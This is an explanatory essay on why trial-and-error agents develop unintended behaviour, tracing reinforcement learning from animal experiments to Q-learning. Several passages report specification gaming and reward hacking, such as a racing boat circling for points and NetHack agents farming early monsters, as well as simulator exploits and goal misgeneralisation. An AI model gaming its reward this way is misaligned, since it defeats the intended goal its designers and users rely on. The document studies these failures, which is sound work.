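# How simulated agents that learn by trial and error come to behave in ways nobody intended

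## Agents, rewards and drives: the terms and one small example

A simulated agent is a computer program that observes an artificial world, acts in it and changes its behaviour according to the results. Researchers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the training process receives a number, the reward, after each action, and the agent must find by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward over time. They have used this method to beat champions at Go and poker and to control the plasma in fusion reactors. It has also long produced behaviour that nobody asked for. Some agents collect points but neglect the task, and others pursue something that only happened to accompany the reward.

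The term "reinforcement learning" comes from experimental psychology. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that psychologists use "reinforcement" to mean an event that follows a response and makes that response more likely in the same situation. Engineers borrowed the word and the principle, and a small vocabulary grew up around them.

### The loop of action and reward

Everything outside the agent is its environment, which here means the simulated world, including its physics, rules and objects. The agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. One time step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the agent picks again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and it gives each possible action a probability in each state. For example, a policy might give an agent at a red door a 90% chance of turning left and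 a 10% chance of turning right.

The reward is a single number, which can be positive, negative or zero, and the designers decide what it depends on. They can base it only on final success, only on failure, or on the agent's behaviour from moment to moment, and they can combine several criteria in a weighted sum. The number goes to the training process, which uses it to strengthen or weaken behaviour, and the agent need not perceive it.

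Training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the next step, 9 on the step after that, and 8.1 on the third. The value of a situation or action is the total reward, counted this way, that the agent can expect from it. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games or single trips through a maze. At the end of an episode, the world returns to a starting state, but the policy keeps the changes made in training.

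For example, suppose an agent faces two levers and at first pulls each half the time. One standard learning rule keeps a preference score for each lever, both starting at zero, and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential formula. The agent pulls the left lever and receives a reward of 1. The rule subtracts the average reward so far, which is 0, and multiplies the difference by a step size (say 0.4) and by the probability of pulling the other lever (0.5). It adds the result, 0.2, to the left lever's score and subtracts it from the right lever's. The chance of pulling left rises from 50 to about 60 per cent. A reward below the average would have lowered the left lever's score and raised the right lever's.

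Training consists of many such nudges. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy and the nudges adjust the network's weights, so what the agent learns in one situation carries over to others that produce similar activity in the network. This is called generalisation. An agent needs it to cope with situations it has not already met, but it also causes much unintended behaviour.

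Barto points out that the reward evaluates only the action the agent took and does not show which action would have been best. The agent therefore has to explore, trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, because it will never learn to use an option it never tries. The learning rule also has to divide credit among the actions that preceded a reward, a problem called credit assignment. If a chess program is rewarded only for winning after sixty moves, the rule has to spread the credit over all sixty, including the blunders. The rule uses only the reward and what the agent happened to be doing, not what the designers intended.

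### Behaviour that nobody programmed or wanted

Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software, have long argued about the word "emergent". *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, proposes a test with three conditions. First, a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components. Second, an observer who fully knows that design describes the behaviour of the whole running system in different terms. Third, the link between the two descriptions is obscure enough to surprise the observer.

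Surprise is the weak part of this. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) call an outcome surprising if it differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. They add that hindsight makes people overestimate how predictable a result was, so the surprise tends to fade once someone has explained it. They have a good answer to the objection that a program cannot surprise the person who wrote it, which is that many programs produce results no one can work out without running them.

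It is safer to define these terms without reference to the observer's feelings. A behaviour is emergent if it follows from the training and nobody programmed it. An emergent behaviour is unintended if the designers did not want it. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol was emergent and very welcome. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place that move at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and behaviour that defeats the purpose of the task at the other, and they say they have no objective way of telling the two apart. The judgement depends on the intended goal, which is what the designers wanted the agent to achieve, as opposed to what the reward measures.

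Unintended behaviour can have several causes. In reward hacking, the agent gets high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal, like the boat in a racing game that circled for points and never finished the race. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A simulator exploit is a strategy that works only because of a flaw or omission in the simulated world. One simulated robot that was meant to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

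Many researchers count simulator exploits as a kind of reward hacking. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) do so in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues that covers more recent systems. They also give the best reason for distinguishing the two, which is that fixing reward hacking generally means changing what earns reward, whereas fixing a simulator exploit usually means repairing the simulated world.

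Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward and the simulator have no faults. During training, the agent learns to pursue a goal that earns reward but is not the intended one. In new situations where the two goals differ, it still competently pursues the unintended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on game levels where a coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it.

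Plain failure to learn has to be ruled out before the other cases. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. This happens so rarely that, as Dharna and colleagues report, a reward only for this gives an agent nothing to learn from.

An agent that has learned well can also break down in a new setting, and this is easy to mistake for a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of competence. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner past every obstacle while its score fell further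 and further below zero. Only the second failure counts as goal misgeneralisation, and it lowered the score more, since an agent that does nothing usually ends with about 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour there fit some other goal. It does not require the agent to have an inner representation of a goal or a desire for anything.

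None of these distinctions is sharp. Dharna and colleagues call the one between a flawed reward and a flawed environment "necessarily fuzzy", because the two together specify the task. Whether the circling boat exposes a bad score or a badly laid-out course is partly a matter of taste. Outside the laboratory, it is even harder to distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) observes that in realistic settings a wrong goal may itself lead to a failure of capability, and that nobody can yet show conclusively that a system in the published examples had learned a goal that merely correlated with the intended one in training. This warning seems fair, because an observer sees only behaviour, and more than one goal will usually fit it.

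Fixing a failure to learn can also lead to reward hacking. The real aim of NetHack gives no usable signal, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which rewards smaller achievements such as killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

### Learning in one life and evolution over many

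Some of the evidence comes from agents that may never learn anything during their lives. In digital evolution, a program keeps a population of artificial genomes, copies them with random changes, and lets some leave more copies than others. Often a fitness function determines which ones. To evolve a walking robot, an experimenter might measure how far the robot travels under each controller before it falls, and breed from the controllers that took it furthest. Other experiments have no fitness function, and the digital organisms compete for the processor time or memory they need to copy themselves.

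An individual in such a population can keep the same policy from birth to death, because policies change between generations. Evolution therefore adjusts policies more coarsely than reinforcement learning does. It uses only the final result of a life, so it favours everything in a successful genome equally, including responses to situations that never arose. A learning agent can change its policy in response to particular events while it is still alive.

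Evolution and learning can also work together. In the simulations of *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), bodies evolved over generations while each individual learned to control its body during its lifetime. The time the best agents needed to reach a set level of performance fell rapidly over the generations. This resembles an effect Baldwin conjectured more than a century earlier, in which later generations gradually come to do by instinct what earlier ones had to learn.

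Both processes can produce unintended behaviour because they keep whatever scores well, however the score was achieved. Barto describes reinforcement learning itself as a selectional process, which needs variety to select from. An evolved creature that exploits an error in the simulated physics is therefore good evidence of what a scoring rule and a simulator allow, but poor evidence of how a single agent learns to value a colour or a place during its lifetime.

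Evolution can also supply the learner's rewards. Damage tends to hurt, and animals that avoid what hurts generally leave more offspring, without needing to understand the connection.

### The berry creature

Hunger differs from a game score in that the worth of a meal depends on the state of the eater. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a formula. A drive is the distance between an internal quantity and its set level. For hunger alone, the simplest version is

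drive = |set level − present level|

reward = drive before the event − drive after it

Food is rewarding because it brings the body closer to the set level, and anything that pushes the body further from it is punishing. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same definition.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with this reward, a policy that collects the most discounted reward also minimizes the discounted total of deviations from the set level. This result depends on the discounting, because without it the animal has no reason to eat sooner rather than later. For example, with a set level of 0, an animal that starts at hunger 7 and ends at hunger 1 collects a total undiscounted reward of 6 if it eats at once. It also collects 6 if it first starves to hunger 10, because it loses 3 on the way up and gains 9 on the way down.

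In this example, a creature has a hunger level from 0 to 10. The set level is 0, and hunger rises slowly over time. The creature's world contains three kinds of object.

| Object | Colour | Shape | Effect on the creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry | red | round | lowers hunger by 3 |
| Leaf | green | round | none |
| Stone | red | square | pain |

Pain counts as negative reward. A berry eaten at hunger 7 lowers the creature's hunger to 4 and yields a reward of 3. At hunger 2 the same berry yields only 2, since hunger cannot fall below 0, and at hunger 0 it yields nothing. Keramati and Gutkin prefer a curved version of the drive, in which the same food is always worth more to a hungrier animal. If the drive were the square of the hunger level, a berry would be worth 45 at hunger 9 and 21 at hunger 5. The straight version gives 3 in both cases and keeps the arithmetic simple.

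The creature perceives colour, shape and its own hunger, and it starts with no notion of food. Its designers want it to eat berries when hungry and leave the stones alone. What will it learn to approach?

Colour and shape are features, properties to which learning can attach value, but neither alone is enough to identify food. The berry is red and round and provides food. The stone is red but not round and causes pain, while the leaf is round but not red and has no effect. A creature that grew up among berries and leaves could do well by approaching anything red, but would be hurt by its first stone. One that grew up among berries and stones could rely on roundness, but would later waste time on leaves. Even a creature that had met all three and learned to approach only things that are both red and round would approach a red glass bead.

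Langosco and colleagues gave a trained agent a similar choice. They rewarded it for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes that held a yellow gem, which matched the original goal in colour, and a red line, which matched it in shape. The agent usually went to the gem. The training reward fitted both choices equally well, so the preference for colour must have come from the learner or from the way the maze looked to it. For the berry creature, the outcome will depend on which objects it meets, how often it meets them, and how its learning rule divides the credit for a meal between red and round when both are present.

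## What animal experiments showed about reward and association, 1898 to 1972

Long before anyone simulated a hungry creature, psychologists were asking how strongly an animal learns to associate a meal with each of the events that came before it. They started from a simpler idea, that a reward makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever it did just before.

In 1898 Edward Thorndike reported experiments in which he shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would claw and push at everything until it happened to work the latch and reached the food. On later trials it spent less and less time on other movements. Thorndike concluded that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the response that preceded the reward, and later called this the law of effect. *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001)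 describes it as the first such theory. The agent with two levers, whose preference for the left one rose after a reward, followed a numerical version of this law.

The law does not define reward. Defining it as anything that strengthens behaviour makes the law true by definition, and *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, a university course text, notes that this satisfies few people. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed a more useful definition, that an event reinforces behaviour if it reduces a drive. Experimenters can test this because they can control a drive such as hunger in advance by withholding food. Keramati and Gutkin's formula makes Hull's claim precise by setting reward equal to the fall in drive. From the 1990s, programmers wrote such drives into simulated creatures.

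Hull's claim is too narrow, though. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories and doesn't reduce their hunger. In nature a sweet taste usually comes with sugar, and the rats pursue the taste even without the sugar.

### Pigeons on a feeding clock

Under the law of effect, a reward can strengthen a response that did not cause it. Skinner tested this in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He brought eight pigeons down to 75 per cent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every fifteen seconds a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their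 heads and bodies like pendulums.

Skinner thought the birds formed these habits by accident. If food arrived while a bird was turning, the bird would turn more often, so the next meal was more likely to arrive during another turn. One pigeon, fed once a minute, developed a hop from its right foot to its left. When Skinner turned off the feeder, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. The hop returned when feeding resumed. After Skinner extinguished the hop a second time and resumed feeding, the bird walked about the cage instead and never hopped again, as one would expect if the habit depended on chance.

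Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but observed the birds more closely, recording what each one did and when, and came to a different view. They fed four pigeons either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Soon after a meal the birds circled, flapped or pecked the floor, and this varied from bird to bird. As the next meal approached, each bird settled on one action and kept it up until the food came. In all four birds that action eventually became pecking the wall that held the feeder.

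Accidental reward does not easily explain how the pecking began. In the first sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening, and food followed this behaviour most often. By the law of effect it should have grown stronger, but it abruptly disappeared. One bird never pecked in its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth. Once a bird had begun to peck, it never changed to another final action, although each had at least 45 more sessions. Pigeons naturally peck at grain. Because food came at predictable times, the passage of time had become a signal for it, and the birds began to peck before it arrived.

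Skinner stood by the original result. "I am quite sure of my original observation," he wrote in a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, and he had repeated the demonstration many times in lectures. The dispute is about the explanation, and further evidence counts against accident. Several researchers trained pigeons to peck a key for food and then delivered the food regardless. Since the birds were pecking when the first free meals arrived, accidental reward should have kept them pecking. According to *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, in many of these studies pecking declined, often nearly to zero. Accident probably still explains some rituals, though not the pecking, since hopping from foot to foot is not a feeding movement and Staddon and Simmelhag concede that their account does not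 cover every case.

### Treating the token as food

Keller and Marian Breland had trained under Skinner and made a business of teaching animals to perform in zoos, shop displays and television commercials. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success, when they described a series of failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961).

One raccoon quickly learned to pick up a coin for food. But when it also had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When it had to deposit two coins for food, it spent minutes at a time rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no reward and delayed the food, yet it got worse, and the Brelands abandoned the display.

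Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each meal. They did this briskly at first, but after weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. In the end a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier made the behaviour stronger. Chickens that had learned to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide also developed a habit that interfered with the task. About a fifth of them began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

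The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Each animal was handling the token as its species handles food. Raccoons rub the shells off crayfish, and pigs root. The Brelands were working trainers who reported few counts and no comparison groups, so their reports do not show exactly what caused the drift. But poor training is an unlikely cause, since the animals had performed well before the drift began.

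Experiments on pigeons supplied the missing controls. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit a key on the wall for a few seconds and then delivered grain, whether or not the bird had touched the key. Lewon and Domjan (2026) report in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, and most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40. Accidental reward might have strengthened the pecking once it started, but it cannot explain the first peck. Control groups did not reliably peck the key when the light came after the food or the two came separately.

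In a 1969 experiment, Williams and Williams cancelled the grain for a trial if the pigeon pecked the lit key, so a bird could get every meal by leaving the key alone. Ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start all came to peck, and nine persisted. Other birds, which had earlier earned food by pecking, kept pecking for over a thousand trials after the rule changed. A learner that only chose whatever brought it the most food would have stopped.

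These birds had learned that the light predicts food, rather than which action produces it. This is called Pavlovian conditioning, after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at a sound that had regularly come before their meals. Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that the signal evokes the behaviour that food would evoke, which fits both the pecking at the key and the rooting at the coins. This explanation is incomplete, because pigeons also came to peck a key that signalled relief from electric shock, and nobody has shown that shock makes pigeons peck. Even so, animals can come to direct behaviour at a signal for reward, and they sometimes lose the reward as a result.

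### Which features an animal learns about

A meal or a shock usually follows many cues at once, and animals do not learn about all of them equally. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they drank. They then gave some of the rats an electric shock and made others ill, for example with X-rays. According to Garcia's (1981) summary, the shocked rats avoided water that came with the light and noise but still drank sweet water, while the sick rats did the reverse.

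The crossed pattern makes the experiment persuasive, because if taste were just easier to notice than light and noise, rats in both groups would have learned more about taste. Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia's group repeated the experiment with food pellets, using their size and taste as the two features, and got the same pattern. Shock made the rats avoid a size, and illness made them avoid a taste. A retrospective, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, says that the original study lacked important controls, which later work addressed. Rats apparently start life more ready to connect certain features with certain outcomes.

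What an animal has already learned also affects what it learns next. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), Kamin trained hungry rats to press a bar for food, then sounded a noise or switched on a light for three minutes. A brief shock followed, whatever the rat did. Rats that expect a shock stop pressing, so Kamin measured learning by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing.

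One group of rats had eight trials in which light and noise came together before the shock. When Kamin tested the light alone, their ratio was 0.05, so they had learned to fear it. Another group first had sixteen trials in which the noise alone preceded the shock, then the same eight trials with both signals. Their ratio for the light was 0.45, about the same as the 0.44 for rats that had never had the light before a shock. Learning about the noise had completely blocked learning about the light. Kamin's companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, reported that light could also block noise, and that three times as many trials with both signals did not overcome blocking.

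The rats had noticed the light, although Kamin first thought they might not have. Of 153 rats already trained on one signal, 106 pressed relatively more when the second signal first appeared with it, and only 17 pressed less. Kamin eventually proposed that an animal learns only when the outcome surprises it. The noise already predicted the shock, so the light added no information.

Blocking depends on earlier training, but one feature can also reduce learning about another when both are present from the first trial. Pavlov had named this effect overshadowing. Kamin paired a light with a quiet noise for eight trials. The ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise, although rats do learn about the same noise when it is presented alone.

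### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned surprise into arithmetic. After each trial, the association between a feature and the outcome changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the association for one feature, and ΔV is the change in it. Both α and β are between 0 and 1. α is larger for more noticeable features, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ is the strength that the outcome can support in the long run, so it is higher for a bigger meal or a stronger shock. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the features present, which is what the animal expects. The bracket is the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

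The Rescorla–Wagner rule calculates the error from the sum of the features' predictions. In earlier theories, as Pearce and Bouton explain, each feature learned from its own error, λ − V. Red and round would each have come to predict a whole berry, and together they would have predicted two. Under the newer rule, their predictions add up to one berry.

Suppose the berry creature has met only berries so far and is equally hungry each time, with λ = 1 and β = 1. It notices colour more than shape, so α is 0.3 for red and 0.1 for round. At the first berry it expects nothing, so the surprise is 1, and red gains 0.3 and round gains 0.1. At the second berry it expects 0.4, so the surprise is 0.6, and red gains 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and round gains 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

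| Berries eaten | Red | Round | Total expected | Surprise at the next berry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Many | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The creature now predicts berries perfectly. Round would have reached a value of 1 on its own, but red has overshadowed it, so it stops at 0.25. The creature then meets its first stone, which is red and square. Red has a value of 0.75 and square has none yet, so the creature expects three quarters of a berry's value from an object that will hurt it. As with the maze agent that preferred the yellow gem, the reward fitted either feature. Here, red gained more value than round only because it was more noticeable.

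The correction also makes the creature expect less from berries, although berries have not changed. If pain counts as λ = −1, the surprise at the stone is −1 − 0.75, or −1.75. Red loses 0.525 and falls to 0.225, while square, with an α of 0.1, falls to −0.175. The creature now expects 0.475 from a berry, less than half of what it expected before.

A feature can acquire a negative value even if nothing bad ever accompanies it. Suppose the creature had met a leaf instead of the stone. Because leaves are round, it would have expected 0.25, but it would have found nothing. With α for green at 0.3, the value of green would have dropped to −0.075, lowering the creature's expectations of other green things. Psychologists call such a feature a conditioned inhibitor, and Pearce and Bouton count the prediction of inhibitors among the rule's main successes. With enough experience of all three objects,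 the creature can get every prediction right, for example with values of 0 for red, 1 for round, and −1 each for square and green.

Blocking follows from the same sum. If the creature first eats red pulp of no particular shape, only red gains value. After enough pulp, red alone predicts the whole meal, so the bracket is close to zero. When the creature then eats eight ordinary berries, round gains almost nothing, however often it appears. The table compares this with Kamin's rats, which had zero, four or sixteen trials with the noise alone before eight trials with noise and light together.

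| Trials with the first feature alone | Kamin's rats: ratio for the light (0.50 = no effect) | Creature: value of round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The two columns use different scales, but in both, earlier training reduces what the learner picks up about the added cue, and four trials of that training reduce it only partly. The rule also explains why blocking failed when Kamin made the shock much stronger from the moment he introduced the light. Those rats did learn about the light, with a ratio of 0.14. A stronger shock raises λ, which makes the outcome surprising again. If berries doubled in value for the creature that had already learned about red, the surprise would be 1 and round would gain 0.1 from the first berry.

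### What the rule does not explain

Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, judged that few models in experimental psychology had been as influential, and listed uses of it in fields as different as social psychology and the study of colour after-effects. In 2026 it inspired a model of what trained AI agents come to value. The Rescorla-Wagner model nevertheless has several known faults.

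The first concerns α, which is fixed for each feature in the equation. In 1959 Lubow and Moore found that animals that had repeatedly met a signal with no consequence were slower to learn about it later, when it did predict something. Those early exposures change nothing in the equation, because the animal expects nothing and gets nothing. Rescorla and Wagner acknowledged that exposure might alter α but gave no formula for it. Other theorists made changes in attention central to their accounts. Pearce and Hall (1980) describe two families of explanation for failures to learn such as blocking, one in which a predicted outcome loses its ability to produce learning and one in which the signal loses that ability. Pearce and Bouton find evidence for both and think blocking probably has more than one cause.

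The rule does not easily explain another of Kamin's results. An unexpected second shock, five seconds after the usual one, also helped rats learn about the added light. But the same extra shock did not speed up learning in rats that started from scratch. It therefore did not act like a stronger shock, so a higher λ does not explain why it helped.

Garcia and Koelling's rats are a clearer exception. When two features appear together, they share the same β and the same surprise, so the relative amounts the animal learns about them depend only on their α values. If taste gains more than light when illness follows, it should also gain more when shock follows, but the rats learned more about light when shock followed. To fit this result, α has to depend on the pairing of feature and outcome, so the modeler has to add the animal's inborn biases by hand.

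Adding up features also fails when a combination means something different from its parts. Suppose red things are food and round things are food, but things that are both red and round are not. The rule would predict food most strongly for the things that are both. Animals can learn such patterns. Modellers usually fix the rule by treating the combination as a separate feature, but they must then decide which combinations the creature can perceive.

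Finally, the rule produces associations, not actions. A value of 0.75 for red does not determine whether the creature will approach a stone, bite it or walk past, and the pigeons that lost meals by pecking show that the step from expectation to action matters. The rule also treats each trial as a single moment, so the creature has no way to credit the path that led to the bush for the berry it found there.

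## Turning reward into algorithms, and the first reward loops, 1988 to 1999

A learner can give the path to the berry bush its share of the credit by correcting each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the outcome. Sutton (1988) analysed this method, called temporal-difference learning, in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*.

Sutton's example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of rain, and on Tuesday 75 per cent. The conventional method is to wait until Saturday and compare all the week's forecasts with the weather. A forecaster who uses temporal-difference learning raises the prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a similar method in 1959. It compared its evaluations of successive board positions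 and used the difference to adjust the earlier evaluation.

### How a lamp comes to be worth something

When the thing to predict is reward, the simplest version of the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate of the value of state s, r is the reward on the next step, and s′ is the state that follows. γ is the discount factor, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves with each update. The bracketed term is the surprise, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but it now includes γV(s′), so the estimate reflects expected future reward as well as the reward just received.

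Suppose a lamp lights, then there is a dark pause of one step, and then food worth 3 appears, which the agent eats. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sight of the food is worth 3, the pause is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the lamp is worth 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. The agent starts with all three estimates at zero and learns at a rate of 0.1.

| Visits | Lamp | Pause | Food in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with food | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
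| 2 with food | 0 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 10 with food | 0.17 | 0.71 | 1.95 |
| 50 with food | 2.16 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| Very many with food | 2.43 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| Then 7 without food | 2.37 | 2.30 | 1.43 |
| Then 20 more without food | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The first meal changes only the state just before it. On the next visit the pause gains a little, because it now leads to something of value, and the lamp starts to gain on the visit after that. (For the last two rows, the agent still reaches the place where the food used to be but finds nothing to eat.)

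Once the food is gone, value also starts to fall first at the place where the food used to be, then at the pause, and only then at the lamp, so for a while the agent values the lamp almost as highly as ever. Under the one-step rule, the lamp's value takes 27 visits to halve. If the agent instead compared the lamp directly with what eventually followed, each visit without food would remove a tenth of the lamp's value, halving it in about seven visits (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

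Sutton's methods have a setting, λ, that controls how far back each correction reaches. With λ at 0.5, the latest prediction gets the whole correction, the one before it gets half, and the one before that gets a quarter. At 0 the method is the one-step rule, and at 1 the changes to the predictions add up to the same total as if it had waited for the outcome.

All of this assumes that the agent is still learning. Designers often fix an agent's policy before putting it to use, and an agent whose learning has been switched off will keep valuing the lamp at 2.43 however often the food fails to appear.

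A state can even gain value when no reward has ever followed it. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, gives the example of a learner with only eight short episodes of experience. In one, it moves from state A to state B and receives no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of those end with a reward of 1, so B is worth about three quarters. A learner that averaged outcomes would value A at 0, because its only visit to A led to no reward. Temporal-difference learning, applied repeatedly to the same eight episodes, values A at three quarters as well, because A led to B. Sutton and Barto prefer this answer, and it is the better forecast if what happens in B does not depend on how the learner got there. If it does, the value given to A is unjustified.

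### From predictions to actions

These values do not yet tell an agent what to do. Chris Watkins supplied that step. By his own account in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, his work on it began at a 1987 workshop, when he was bored during a talk and asked the speaker whether they had done any work on animal learning. He was told "Oh that's all been done", but he doubted it. Mathematicians already knew how to calculate the best policy for a world whose workings they knew completely. Watkins wondered whether a small animal living in such a world, seeing one state at a time, could find that policy without knowing how the world worked. His thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), gave a method for doing this that needs no model of the world and only a short memory of events.

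The method, Q-learning, keeps a value for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term with "max" is the highest value the agent currently estimates for any action in the next state. Suppose the berry creature can follow a path to a bush and eat a berry worth 3 there. It learns at a rate of 0.5 and discounts by 0.9. On its first trip, following the path earns nothing and leads to a place that has no value yet, so the path's value stays at zero. Eating the berry then gets a value of 1.5, halfway from 0 to 3. On the second trip, the path leads to a place worth 1.5, which is discounted to 1.35. The path's value moves halfway from 0 to 1.35, reaching 0.675, even though following the path still earns no reward itself.

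A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the value of the best action, so its estimates account for the agent's mistakes. Suppose that on the second trip the creature reaches the bush and bites a stone at random, an action it values at −1. Under Sarsa, the path's value moves towards 0.9 × −1, or −0.9, whereas it still moves towards 1.35 under Q-learning because the creature could have eaten the berry.

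Both methods assign credit according to the order of events, without testing directly whether an action caused the reward. An agent can learn that only indirectly, by trying something else and doing better or worse. A Q-learning agent in the place of Skinner's pigeons, which were fed on a timer whatever they did, could have kept up the same pointless habits. When every action leads to the same food at the same time, every action has the same true value, so an agent can hop from foot to foot indefinitely without losing any reward.

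### Exploration, and what the agent is guaranteed to learn

A common but crude way to make an agent explore is to have it act at random some fraction of the time, often one step in ten, and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. Watkins teaches with pictures of a half-trained Q-learner in a grid of 500 by 500 squares, with one target and one "puddle" where all rewards are negative. The value estimates spread out from the target slowly and unevenly, depending on where the agent happened to wander. Closer in, the agent has "path habits", routes it uses repeatedly although shorter ones exist. It has found something that works and seldom tries anything else, even though neither the reward nor the simulated world is flawed.

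Setting all the initial estimates too high fixes this, because every untried action looks better than the ones the agent has tried. This works well in a small grid, but in a large world the agent would spend most of its time on things not worth trying. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning is only half an algorithm, and that the other half is controlling exploration.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that under certain conditions Q-learning's values become correct with probability 1, which gives the agent the best policy. The world must have a limited number of states and actions, and the agent must keep a table with a separate value for each pair of state and action. It must try every action in every state infinitely often, while its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Their proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card in the deck records the state, action,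 reward and next state from one step the agent took. To replay an action, a player searches down from the top for a card with the right state and action, then tosses a biased coin to decide whether to use it or keep looking. The agent's estimates at any moment are exactly the best possible values in this game, and as the deck grows, the game comes to match the agent's world.

The theorem describes a limit, since no actual agent can keep trying everything forever. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave as intended. Q-learning approaches the policy that collects the most reward, so if going round in circles brings more reward than arriving, a perfect Q-learner will go round in circles.

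### Why a learner with shared features has to generalise

Watkins's grid already needs a table with 250,000 entries for each action, and what the agent learns about one square doesn't help it with the square beside it. A table would be useless to an agent that sees through a camera, because it would hardly ever see exactly the same image twice.

Samuel's program and Sutton's analysis both avoided the table by describing each state with a set of features and adding up a weight for each:

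V(s) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ might be 1 if a yellow light is visible and 0 if not. After each step, each weight changes by the learning rate times the surprise times the value of its feature, so the weights of absent features stay the same. Apart from the term for the next state, this is the calculation that Rescorla and Wagner used.

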